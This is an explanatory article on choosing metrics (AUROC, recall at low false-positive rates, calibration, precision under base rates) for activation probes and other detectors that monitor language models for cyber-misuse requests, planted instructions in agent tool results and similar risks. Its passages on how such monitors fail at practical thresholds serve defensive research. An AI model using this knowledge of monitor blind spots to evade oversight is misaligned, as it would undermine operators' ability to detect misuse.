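# Choosing metrics for concept detection from activations: AUROC, low false-positive rates and calibration

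## How activations become a score and a score becomes a decision

A concept detector is a function that takes a language model's internal activations on a text and returns a numerical score for how strongly one concept, such as deception or a request for harmful help, is present in that text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put such detectors into the public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyber attacks. Their main advantage is their low running cost. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the detector adds only a small calculation, whereas using a second language model of similar size to check every conversation could double the running cost.

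Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well the scores rank texts with the concept above texts without it. People who run a detector need more than a ranking. Gao (2026) notes in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold, and that each false alarm at that threshold stops a task or takes up a human reviewer's time.

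### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of computational blocks called layers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more. Each layer produces one vector per token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and these vectors are called activations. A token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Early layers tend to carry low-level features of the text, and middle to late layers more abstract ones, so detectors often use a layer from around the middle. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to flag high-stakes conversations.

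Most detectors rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If it does, one can measure the concept by how far an activation lies along that direction, and the dot product gives this distance up to a scale factor:

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here x is the activation, w the direction, and d the number of entries in each.

Finding w requires texts labelled as positive if the concept is present and negative if it is absent. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of detection and steering methods, used a language model to write positive responses that incorporate a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The negatives were ordinary responses to independently chosen instructions. The training sets are small, with 144 examples per concept, half of them positive.

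The simplest recipe is difference-in-means. One averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) passes the dot product through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), to turn it into a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. It never changes which of two scores is higher.

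Suppose activations have two dimensions instead of several thousand, and that the positive examples average (2, 1) and the negative examples (1, 0). The difference between these averages is w = (1, 1). A new text with activation (1.6, 0.7) then has a dot product of 2.3 with w, which the sigmoid converts to 0.91.

Nothing in this method makes the score a probability, even though it looks like one. The average negative example scores 0.73 because its dot product is 1. The dot product is measured from the zero point of the activation space, which need not lie halfway between the two classes. Subtracting the midpoint's dot product, here 2, would lower the average negative's score to 0.27 and the new text's to 0.57. The length of w would still be arbitrary. Wu and colleagues, for instance, rescale it to one, which changes how close the scores come to 0 or 1 but not their ranking.

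The other common recipe is to train a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for a linear classifier that one fits to the activations of a layer without altering the model itself, and compared such probes to thermometers. They worked with image classifiers. For language models the standard choice is logistic regression, whose score is

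p = σ(w · x + b)

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which adds −ln p for each positive example and −ln(1 − p) for each negative one. A text with a score of 0.91 adds 0.09 if it is positive and 2.4 if it is negative, so confident mistakes dominate the total. The constant b corrects the offset that caused the problem in the toy example.

Which direction is better depends partly on its purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that difference-in-means uses only the two class averages, while logistic regression uses every training activation and can separate the classes better where the averages are a poor guide. Marks and Tegmark make a case for difference-in-means. If truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts its direction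 away from truth to reduce interference from the unrelated feature. In their experiments on true and false statements, difference-in-means classified about as accurately, and intervening along its directions had more influence on the model's output. The tilt may still be useful when the only goal is detection, and Marks and Tegmark themselves add a similar correction when the new data resemble the training data.

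The detector scores each token in a text and combines the scores into one. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline takes the mean over tokens, and Wu and colleagues take the maximum.

### From a score to a decision

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score need not be a probability, as Howard, Qi and Silva note in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026); any number that tends to be higher for positives will do. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) run a set of harmless prompts through the detector and set the threshold at the score that only a chosen share of them, 1% or 5%, exceeds. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Many papers call this step calibration,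 but "threshold setting" is less confusing because in statistics calibration means agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

Ten invented texts illustrate the consequences. The concept to detect is a request for help with a cyber attack, and the scores resemble those of the uncorrected difference-in-means detector above.

| Text | Content | Concept present? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
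| A | Asks for working ransomware | yes | 0.97 |
| B | Asks for a way into a company's mail server | yes | 0.95 |
| C | Asks how a famous past breach happened | no | 0.93 |
| D | Asks for a fake bank login page | yes | 0.91 |
| E | Asks how to smuggle stolen data out of a network | yes | 0.88 |
| F | Asks for a security review of login code | no | 0.84 |
| G | Asks how to configure a firewall | no | 0.79 |
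| H | Asks for a sorting function | no | 0.72 |
| I | Asks for a summary of a news article | no | 0.66 |
| J | Asks for a pancake recipe | no | 0.58 |

Examples like Text C make this concept hard to detect. Kramár and colleagues keep a separate set of these "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks.

At any threshold each text falls into one of four groups. An alarm on a positive text is a true positive (TP) and an alarm on a negative text a false positive (FP). A positive text without an alarm is a false negative (FN), and a negative text without one a true negative (TN). Four ratios summarise the counts:

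- recall, or true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of positive texts that raise an alarm
- false-positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of negative texts that raise an alarm
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
- base rate = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all texts that are positive

The base rate describes the data and stays at 4 in 10 whatever the threshold. The other three ratios move:

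| Threshold | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 75% | 17% | 75% |

At a threshold of 0.50, every text raises an alarm, including the pancake recipe, and precision drops to the base rate. At 0.90, the alarms are A, B, C and D. The detector misses E, and C is a false alarm. Recall is three quarters because the detector catches three of the four positive texts. Precision is also three quarters, by coincidence, because three of the four alarms are correct. Recall is computed only from the positive texts and the false-positive rate only from the negative ones, so neither changes if one merely adds more texts of the other class. Precision does change, because it counts alarms from both classes.

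Each threshold gives a false-positive rate and a recall, and this pair is called an operating point. The ROC curve plots the operating points for all thresholds, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. For the ten texts, the curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is above 0.97 and no text raises an alarm. The threshold then drops past one text at a time. A and B are two of the four positives, so each moves the curve up by a quarter, to (0, 0.25) and then (0, 0.50). C is one of the six negatives, so it moves the curve right by a sixth, to (0.17, 0.50). D and E are positive and move it up to (0.17, 0.75) and then (0.17, 1). The other five texts are negative, so they move the curve right in steps of a sixth until it reaches (1, 1). A threshold of 0.90 gives the point (0.17, 0.75), and a threshold of 0.50 gives (1, 1).

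The area under this curve is about 0.92. A strip one sixth wide and half the full height contributes 1/12, and a full-height block five sixths wide contributes 5/6. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

### Ranking, errors at a threshold, and probability

An evaluation can test whether the score ranks positives above negatives, whether a fixed threshold produces acceptable errors, and whether the score can be read as a probability. In medical statistics, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) treat these as distinct domains of performance, called discrimination, classification and calibration, in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*.

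The detector ranks the ten texts well. Its only error is to score C, a negative text, above D and E, which are positive. The other 22 of the 24 pairs of a positive and a negative text are in the right order, and that fraction, 0.92, equals the area under the ROC curve.

Whether the detector's errors are acceptable depends on the use. Suppose the operator of a chat service will tolerate alarms on at most 5% of harmless requests. A threshold of 0.50, an obvious default for anyone who reads the scores as probabilities, produces alarms on all of them. A threshold of 0.90 produces alarms on 17%, so neither threshold in the table meets the limit. Raising the threshold to 0.94 removes the alarm on C and meets the limit on these texts, but the detector then misses both D and E, which are half of the attacks.

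The scores are clearly wrong as probabilities. They give the pancake recipe a 58% chance of being a request for help with a cyber attack. If a detector is calibrated, about seven in ten of the texts that score near 0.7 are positive. Here the five lowest-scoring texts average 0.72, and none of them is positive. All ten scores add up to an expected 8.2 positive texts, but only 4 are positive.

A good ranking cannot rule out either failure, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. The same division applied to the ten texts would leave every point of the ROC curve in place, but thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90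 would raise no alarms, and the expected number of positives would fall from 8.2 to 0.08. Conversely, a detector that returned 0.40 for every text would match the base rate exactly but could not rank the texts.

Detectors trained on real activations can also have a high AUROC but miss unsafe cases at a low false-positive rate or be imperfectly calibrated. Gao tested whether a detector could predict if an agent, a language model that uses software tools, would carry out a malicious instruction planted in a tool result it had received. The detector's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao treats the test as underpowered because the plan had called for at least 40 such cases, but a shortfall of two is unlikely to explain why the detector caught none. The best of McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged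 an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but the probes' calibration was imperfect. To choose uncertain cases to send to a larger model for a second check, they therefore picked the texts with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5.

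## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. For the ten texts above, the positive text scored higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, or 0.92 of them, which is also the area under the ROC curve. The two numbers are equal for every detector.

### Counting pairs

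Lowering the threshold past one text at a time traces the ROC curve for n⁺ positive and n⁻ negative texts with no tied scores. Each negative text moves the curve right by 1/n⁻, which adds a strip of that width to the area under it. The strip's height is the recall at that threshold, which is the share of positives that score above that negative. AUROC is the total area, so it equals the average, over all negatives, of the share of positives that score higher. This average is also the share of all n⁺ × n⁻ pairs in which the positive scores higher.

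If a positive and a negative have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. The diagonal cuts a rectangle in half, so the pair adds half as much area as a correct pair. In symbols, with S⁺ and S⁻ for the scores of a random positive and a random negative:

AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Suppose the request for a fake bank login page (D) had scored 0.93, the same as the question about a past breach (C). Texts A and B each outscore all six negatives, D outscores five and ties with one, which counts as half, and E outscores five. That makes 6 + 6 + 5.5 + 5 = 22.5 correct pairs out of 24, an AUROC of 0.94.

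Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, with an example full of ties. A reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal):

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without disease | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
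| Patients with disease | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

There are 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs of one healthy and one diseased patient. Each of the 11 healthy patients with a rating of 4 ranks below 33 diseased patients and ties with 11. With each tie counted as half, these 11 patients contribute 11 × (33 + 5.5) = 423.5. The sum over all five ratings is 2,642, so the AUROC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893.

### Why rescaling the scores changes nothing

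Let g be any strictly increasing function. Then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b. If we replace every score s with g(s), correct pairs stay correct, ties stay tied and wrong pairs stay wrong. AUROC depends only on the number of pairs of each kind, so it stays the same.

The sigmoid is such a function, and so is adding a constant. Suppose the ten texts' dot products all rose by 1 before the sigmoid, perhaps because of an update to the model. The AUROC would still be 0.92, but the code review request (F) and the firewall question (G) would now also score above the old threshold of 0.90, raising the false-positive rate from 17% to 50%. AUROC therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold or whether an existing one still works. It also doesn't reveal poor calibration, as the ovarian tumour example showed.

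### Why researchers use it anyway

The same property lets researchers compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, without choosing a threshold for either. For example, a difference-in-means detector may return dot products in the hundreds, while a logistic probe returns numbers between 0 and 1. Bradley (1997) compared AUROC with accuracy in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation…* and listed not needing a threshold among AUROC's advantages, along with its independence from the base rate and its greater sensitivity in statistical tests.

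AUROC does not depend on the base rate because it is the fraction of positive-negative pairs that are ranked correctly. Doubling the negatives by drawing more from the same source doubles the number of pairs and, on average, the number ranked correctly. A test set that is half attacks therefore gives the same expected AUROC as traffic with one attack in 10,000 requests, though precision would be far lower on the traffic. This holds only if the texts within each class are of the same kind in both places. A benchmark whose negatives are all recipes and news summaries will give a higher AUROC than real traffic that includes security questions.

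AUROC also uses every example, which makes it less noisy than a single point on the curve. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error, writing A for the AUROC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n⁺ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n⁻ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n⁺n⁻)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. For the brain scans, the standard error is 0.032.

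Suppose that scores in each class are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the positives' mean is 2 higher than the negatives'. With 1,000 examples of each class, the AUROC is 0.92 with a standard error of about 0.006. Recall at 1% FPR is 37% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, mainly because it depends on the scores of the ten highest-scoring negatives. Useful AUROC values span only 0.5 to 1, half the range of recall, but AUROC is still about four times as precise after adjusting for this. That precision is useful for an early comparison of methods on a few hundred examples.

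### Equal areas, different detectors

The area under the curve is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. Rates below 1% get a hundredth of the weight, so a detector that caught nothing at any false-positive rate up to 1% could still have an AUROC of 0.99. Nine tenths of the weight goes to rates above 10%, although few chat service operators would accept alarms on more than one in ten harmless requests.

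Detectors with the same AUROC can make different errors, as two invented detectors of cyber attacks show. The "narrow" detector scores 84% of attacks above every harmless request. The other 16% are in a language missing from its training data, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of harmless requests. The "broad" detector scores every attack above 84% of harmless requests. The other 16% of harmless requests are security questions, and their scores are distributed exactly like those of attacks. Each detector ranks 84% of the pairs of one attack and one harmless request correctly and has a 50% chance of being right on each of the rest, so both AUROCs are 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92.

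| False-positive rate | Recall, narrow detector | Recall, broad detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 6% |
| 5% | 85% | 31% |
| 10% | 86% | 63% |
| 16% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 92% | 100% |

The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 14%. An operator with a 1% limit would catch 13 times as many attacks with the narrow detector as with the broad one. The broad detector would be the better first filter if the operator wanted to miss no attacks and a second model could check a sixth of all traffic.

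ROC curves often cross. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) cites a comparison of classifiers on ten standard datasets, only one of which had a classifier whose curve was highest throughout. Hand says this is to be expected because researchers tend to compare variants that differ by small adjustments, so their curves lie close together.

Activation-based detectors show the effect too. Gao trained a detector to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, then retrained it with an objective that counted only performance at false-positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by AUROC would have kept the original detector, which was worse for this use. Gao had already seen the test results when trying this,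 and a version aimed at a 5% false-positive rate lowered recall from 72% to 57%. The experiment is therefore better evidence of AUROC's limits than of the training method's benefits.

### Averages over concepts and datasets

Benchmarks often condense the results further by averaging each method's AUROC over many concepts, as AxBench does. Suppose one method has an AUROC of 0.98 on 19 concepts and 0.50, no better than chance, on the twentieth. Its mean is 0.956, the same as that of a method that scores 0.956 on all twenty. Someone who needs to detect the twentieth concept can't tell from the means which method to use.

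The mean AUROC across datasets can also look perfect when no single threshold works for all of them. For example, if positives all score 0.9 and negatives all score 0.7 on one dataset, and 0.6 and 0.3 on another, each AUROC is 1. But a threshold low enough to catch the second dataset's positives also flags all of the first dataset's negatives. If the datasets are of equal size, pooling them before counting pairs reveals the problem by lowering the AUROC to 0.75.

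Pooling can also inflate AUROC. Suppose one dataset has 90 positives and 10 negatives, another has the reverse, and a detector scores 1 on everything in the first and 0 on everything in the second. The detector distinguishes only the datasets, not the concept, so its AUROC is 0.5 within each dataset but 0.90 on the pooled data. The safest practice is to report each dataset separately, along with the worst result.

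The same holds for error rates at a fixed threshold. One of Gao's comparison detectors, which used only the visible text, raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless agent tasks overall. All of these false alarms came from tasks in the messaging tool Slack, where the rate was 14%. The number of cases was small, but an operator who saw only the overall rate would have had no reason to look at Slack.

### Hand's objection and the reply

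Crossing curves were a known problem when Hand wrote. His own argument is that AUROC implies a different view of the cost of errors for every classifier. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a missed positive, so that the two add up to 1. With a base rate of π, the expected loss per text at threshold t is

L(c, t) = c(1 − π) · FPR(t) + (1 − c)π · (1 − recall(t))

For each c, some threshold makes this loss smallest. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best threshold satisfies

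c = πf⁺(t) / [πf⁺(t) + (1 − π)f⁻(t)]

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the densities of the positive and negative scores. The right-hand side is the share of positives among texts with a score of t. An alarm is thus worth raising when the chance that the text is positive exceeds c.

Researchers seldom know c when they evaluate a detector, but they could average the smallest achievable loss over a range of plausible values. That requires weights. If one weights each threshold by the density of all texts at that score, πf⁺(t) + (1 − π)f⁻(t), the denominator above cancels and the average loss becomes

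π(1 − π) ∫ [f⁺(t) · FPR(t) + f⁻(t) · (1 − recall(t))] dt = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

The last step works because each of the two terms integrates to the probability that a negative outscores a positive. Ranking detectors by AUROC is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss, with the weights in each average taken from that detector's own scores. These weights can differ between detectors, even though the harm of a missed attack does not depend on which detector missed it. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

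The narrow and broad detectors both have an AUROC of 0.92, but the two values rest on opposite assumptions about which error is worse. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the narrow detector's AUROC puts 58% of the weight on a miss being about six times as bad as a false alarm, and 42% on misses not mattering at all. The broad detector's AUROC uses the same weights with misses and false alarms swapped. If a false alarm is instead ten times as bad as a miss for both detectors, the broad detector's smallest loss is about six times the narrow one's, because the broad detector does best by never raising an alarm.

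Hand's remedy, the H measure, averages the loss over the same distribution of costs for every classifier. The default is a beta distribution that peaks where the two errors are equally costly. On a small set of bank customers, H and AUROC ranked two classifiers in opposite orders. The first had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035) and the second had the higher AUROC (0.591 against 0.567). Both classifiers were close to useless and the differences are tiny, so the example shows only that reversals can happen. Users of H still need to think about costs, because its default treats the two errors symmetrically. With balanced classes, it would give the narrow and broad detectors the same value, just as AUROC does.

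Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that the operator always finds the best threshold for the given costs, which they call overly optimistic, since the best threshold on validation data may not be the best on new data. In their version one draws c uniformly between 0 and 1, picks a text at random and uses its score as the threshold. With balanced classes, and on a scale where equal costs make the loss an error rate, the expected loss is

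(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

This expected loss again falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the threshold is chosen the same way for every classifier, so the charge of incoherence fails. But even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of a quarter, because a threshold set at a randomly chosen text's score often lies far from the boundary between the classes.

In a rejoinder, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) concede that AUROC is coherent when the operator flags a fixed share of cases, as in medical screening with limited staff. They object that it then treats flagging almost nobody and flagging almost everybody as equally likely. In their later *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021), they add that giving these options equal weight is a strong assumption rather than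 a neutral expression of ignorance. For example, someone screening for a disease that affects one person in two million will not want to flag 90% of the population.

Which side is right depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If the operator minimises a weighted sum of errors, as Kramár and colleagues do with their ten-to-one weighting, Hand's objection applies, because using AUROC amounts to assuming different error costs for different detectors. If the operator instead fixes the false-positive rate, for example by allowing alarms on 1% of harmless requests, AUROC is coherent because it averages recall over the same false-positive rates for every detector, but nearly all of those rates are irrelevant to that operator. In both cases, the practical objection is that the average includes conditions under which nobody would run the detector.

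### Text-only baselines

Even over the right range, a high AUROC may reflect only the choice of words in the test set. If every attack contains "exploit" and no harmless request does, a detector that searches for that word has an AUROC of 1. If a probe on activations had the same AUROC on that test set, its score would not be evidence that the model represents harmful intent.

Garg (2026) proposes a remedy in *How High Is 0.6?*, which compares each probe's score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a simple classifier achieves from surface features of the input, such as counts of short sequences of letters or words (n-grams). The ceiling is the best score the full input allows, which Garg usually sets to 1 for published language-model probes. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe closes:

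(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg worked with accuracy and explained variance, but the reasoning applies equally to AUROC.

Some well-known results look weak by this standard. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. An n-gram classifier reaches 0.92 to 0.98 on the same conversations, and every probe's accuracy is within the classifier's margin of error. A language model wrote the conversations to reveal these attributes, so the classifier was almost bound to match the probes. Garg notes that the test doesn't show whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users.

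Marks and Tegmark's truth probes do better, at least across datasets. On their two datasets of number comparisons, the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a good probe score there means little. But when Garg trained the n-gram classifier on those datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, which is chance. The probes reached 0.97, closing 94% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and a perfect score. Testing on differently worded data is a much stronger check than testing on a held-out portion of the training set.

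The floor set by a text classifier depends on how good the classifier is. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain information about the label that the text lacks, and a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. A probe that beats a word-count classifier uses information that word counts miss, and this may justify using the probe, since it takes little compute.

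AUROC can understate what activations add to a word-based detector, so the comparison should also cover the false-positive rates that matter. In Gao's test on high-stakes inputs, a word-based detector had an AUROC of 0.940 and an activation probe 0.945. At thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate, the word-based detector caught 38% of the high-stakes inputs, the probe 50%, and a combination of the two 64%. The actual false-positive rates were 0.3%, 1.0% and 0.7%, so the probe's lead over the word-based detector may partly reflect its looser threshold, but the combination caught more than the probe with fewer false alarms.

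## How base rates, costs and use decide which errors matter

Almost all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose we run it on a million conversations, 100 of which contain a request for help with a cyber attack. It correctly flags 90 of these, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations. That makes 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

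### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If π is the base rate, correct alarms make up a share π · recall of all texts, and false alarms a share (1 − π) · FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = π · recall / [π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR]

Lowering the false-positive rate in the example while holding recall at 90% gives:

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
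|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

A real detector would also lose recall as its threshold rose, so the table is optimistic. The same rule is easier to use with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × recall / FPR

Before an alarm, the odds that a conversation is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 90 in the first row and 9,000 in the last. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would improve the odds by only a ninth, whereas the false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which improves the odds by the same factor.

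Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The example is a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but keeping perfect recall and allowing one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records lowers it to about 2%.

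In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured how the base rate affects the precision of detectors that flag agents following an attacker's planted instructions. These detectors read the record of an agent's tool calls rather than its activations, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and normal sessions, the same error rates would give a precision of 80%. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

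Precision depends on the kind of negative examples as well as their number. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of hard negatives, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A precision figure therefore needs a stated base rate and a description of the negatives. Since the true attack rate is usually unknown, it helps to report precision at several rates. By the odds formula, this detector's precision would be about 4% at a 1% attack rate and 31% at 10%.

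### From a budget or a cost to an operating point

A review budget can fix the threshold without any estimate of costs. Suppose the million conversations arrive in one day and reviewers can read 200 of them. The threshold must then satisfy

100 · recall + 999,900 · FPR = 200

Recall lies between 0 and 100%, so the false-positive rate must lie between 0.01% and 0.02%. The operator can find the threshold without labels by using the 200th-highest score on a typical day.

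Reviewers who have time to read every alarm may still not take each one seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he drew on studies of staff in power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. In the example above, at least half the alarms would be false even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

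Where the operator can compare the harm of the two errors, the expected cost per text is

cost = C_FP · (1 − π) · FPR + C_FN · π · (1 − recall)

Here C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed positive. This formula is the loss in Hand's argument, and the costs can be in any unit. The next table applies it to the million conversations and the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.92. The last three columns give the total cost if a miss is 100, 1,000 or 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

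| FPR | Recall | False alarms | Misses | Cost at 100:1 | Cost at 1,000:1 | Cost at 10,000:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 99,990 | 24 | 102,000 | 124,000 | 340,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 9,999 | 63 | 16,000 | 73,000 | 640,000 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 1,000 | 86 | 9,600 | 87,000 | 861,000 |
| No alarms | 0% | 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best row is different for each cost ratio. At 100 to 1, the detector is barely better than raising no alarms, and at 10 to 1, no row would be better than raising none.

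The formula also gives a rule for moving along the ROC curve. Lowering the threshold pays as long as

gain in recall / gain in FPR > C_FP · (1 − π) / (C_FN · π)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the base rate is one in 10,000, the right-hand side is 10. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increases recall by 23 points, a ratio of about 26, so the change is worthwhile. Raising it further to 10% adds another 39 points of recall, but the ratio is only about 4, which is below 10. If the scores were calibrated probabilities, the operator could compute the threshold just from how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

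An operator can also set a minimum recall at a given false-positive rate and reject any detector that falls short. Gao decided in advance that a usable detector had to reach 80% recall at false-positive rates of both 5% and 10%. A detector that combined activations with the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, but its recall was 64% at the 5% rate and 74% at the 10% rate.

### Blocking requests and filling a review queue

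When an alarm blocks a request, every false alarm means a legitimate user is refused. An operator would naturally limit the share of harmless requests the system blocks, so the relevant metric is recall at that false-positive rate, with the rate measured on ordinary traffic. Precision matters less here because it also depends on how many attacks the detector stops, which doesn't change the harm to legitimate users.

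Classifiers that screen conversations need very low false-positive rates to be practical to deploy. Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used language models to check inputs and outputs, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, or 3,800 per million (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues regarded this rate as an obstacle to deployment and reduced the share of flagged traffic to 0.05%, or 500 per million. Performance at such low false-positive rates has little effect on ordinary AUROC, so Anthropic researchers have also averaged recall over false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale.

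A strong average result may not carry over to these decisions. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared text-based detectors of planted instructions on ranking and on allow-or-block decisions under a false-positive limit. Transformer-based models did best overall, but a simple word-based model remained competitive on harmless prompts written to look like attacks.

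In a review queue, a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and a place that could have gone to a real case. The metric to report is the number of true cases among the alarms that reviewers have time to read. If they have time for 200, the detector in the cost table would give them about 6 attacks and 194 harmless conversations. That is roughly 300 times as many attacks as they would find in 200 random conversations, but about 94 of the 100 attacks would never reach a reviewer.

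### Passing cases to a stronger classifier

A detector that needs little compute can also act as a first stage, deciding which texts to send to a classifier that needs more. A false alarm then adds one call to that classifier, but if the detector misses an attack, no later stage sees it. It therefore makes sense to fix recall and measure how much harmless text the detector passes on at that recall.

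*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports the false-positive rate at 90% recall for probes that detect when a model has called a tool incorrectly. The rate averaged about 34% in the later layers of models with 70 billion parameters, and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. Such a probe would be useless for blocking calls. As a first stage for the larger models, it could still filter out about two thirds of the correct calls before they reach the second classifier.

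Cunningham and colleagues used the same reasoning at Anthropic. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second. The average compute per conversation was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a second-stage call, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Further savings had to come from a first stage that used less compute, and the final design uses a linear probe there. That design uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier they started with.

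Kramár and colleagues scored cyber-misuse probes for Gemini on nine test sets, four to measure false alarms and five to measure missed attacks, and combined the nine error rates into one weighted average. They gave each false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, each miss rate a weight of 5, and each false-positive rate on hard negatives a weight of 2.

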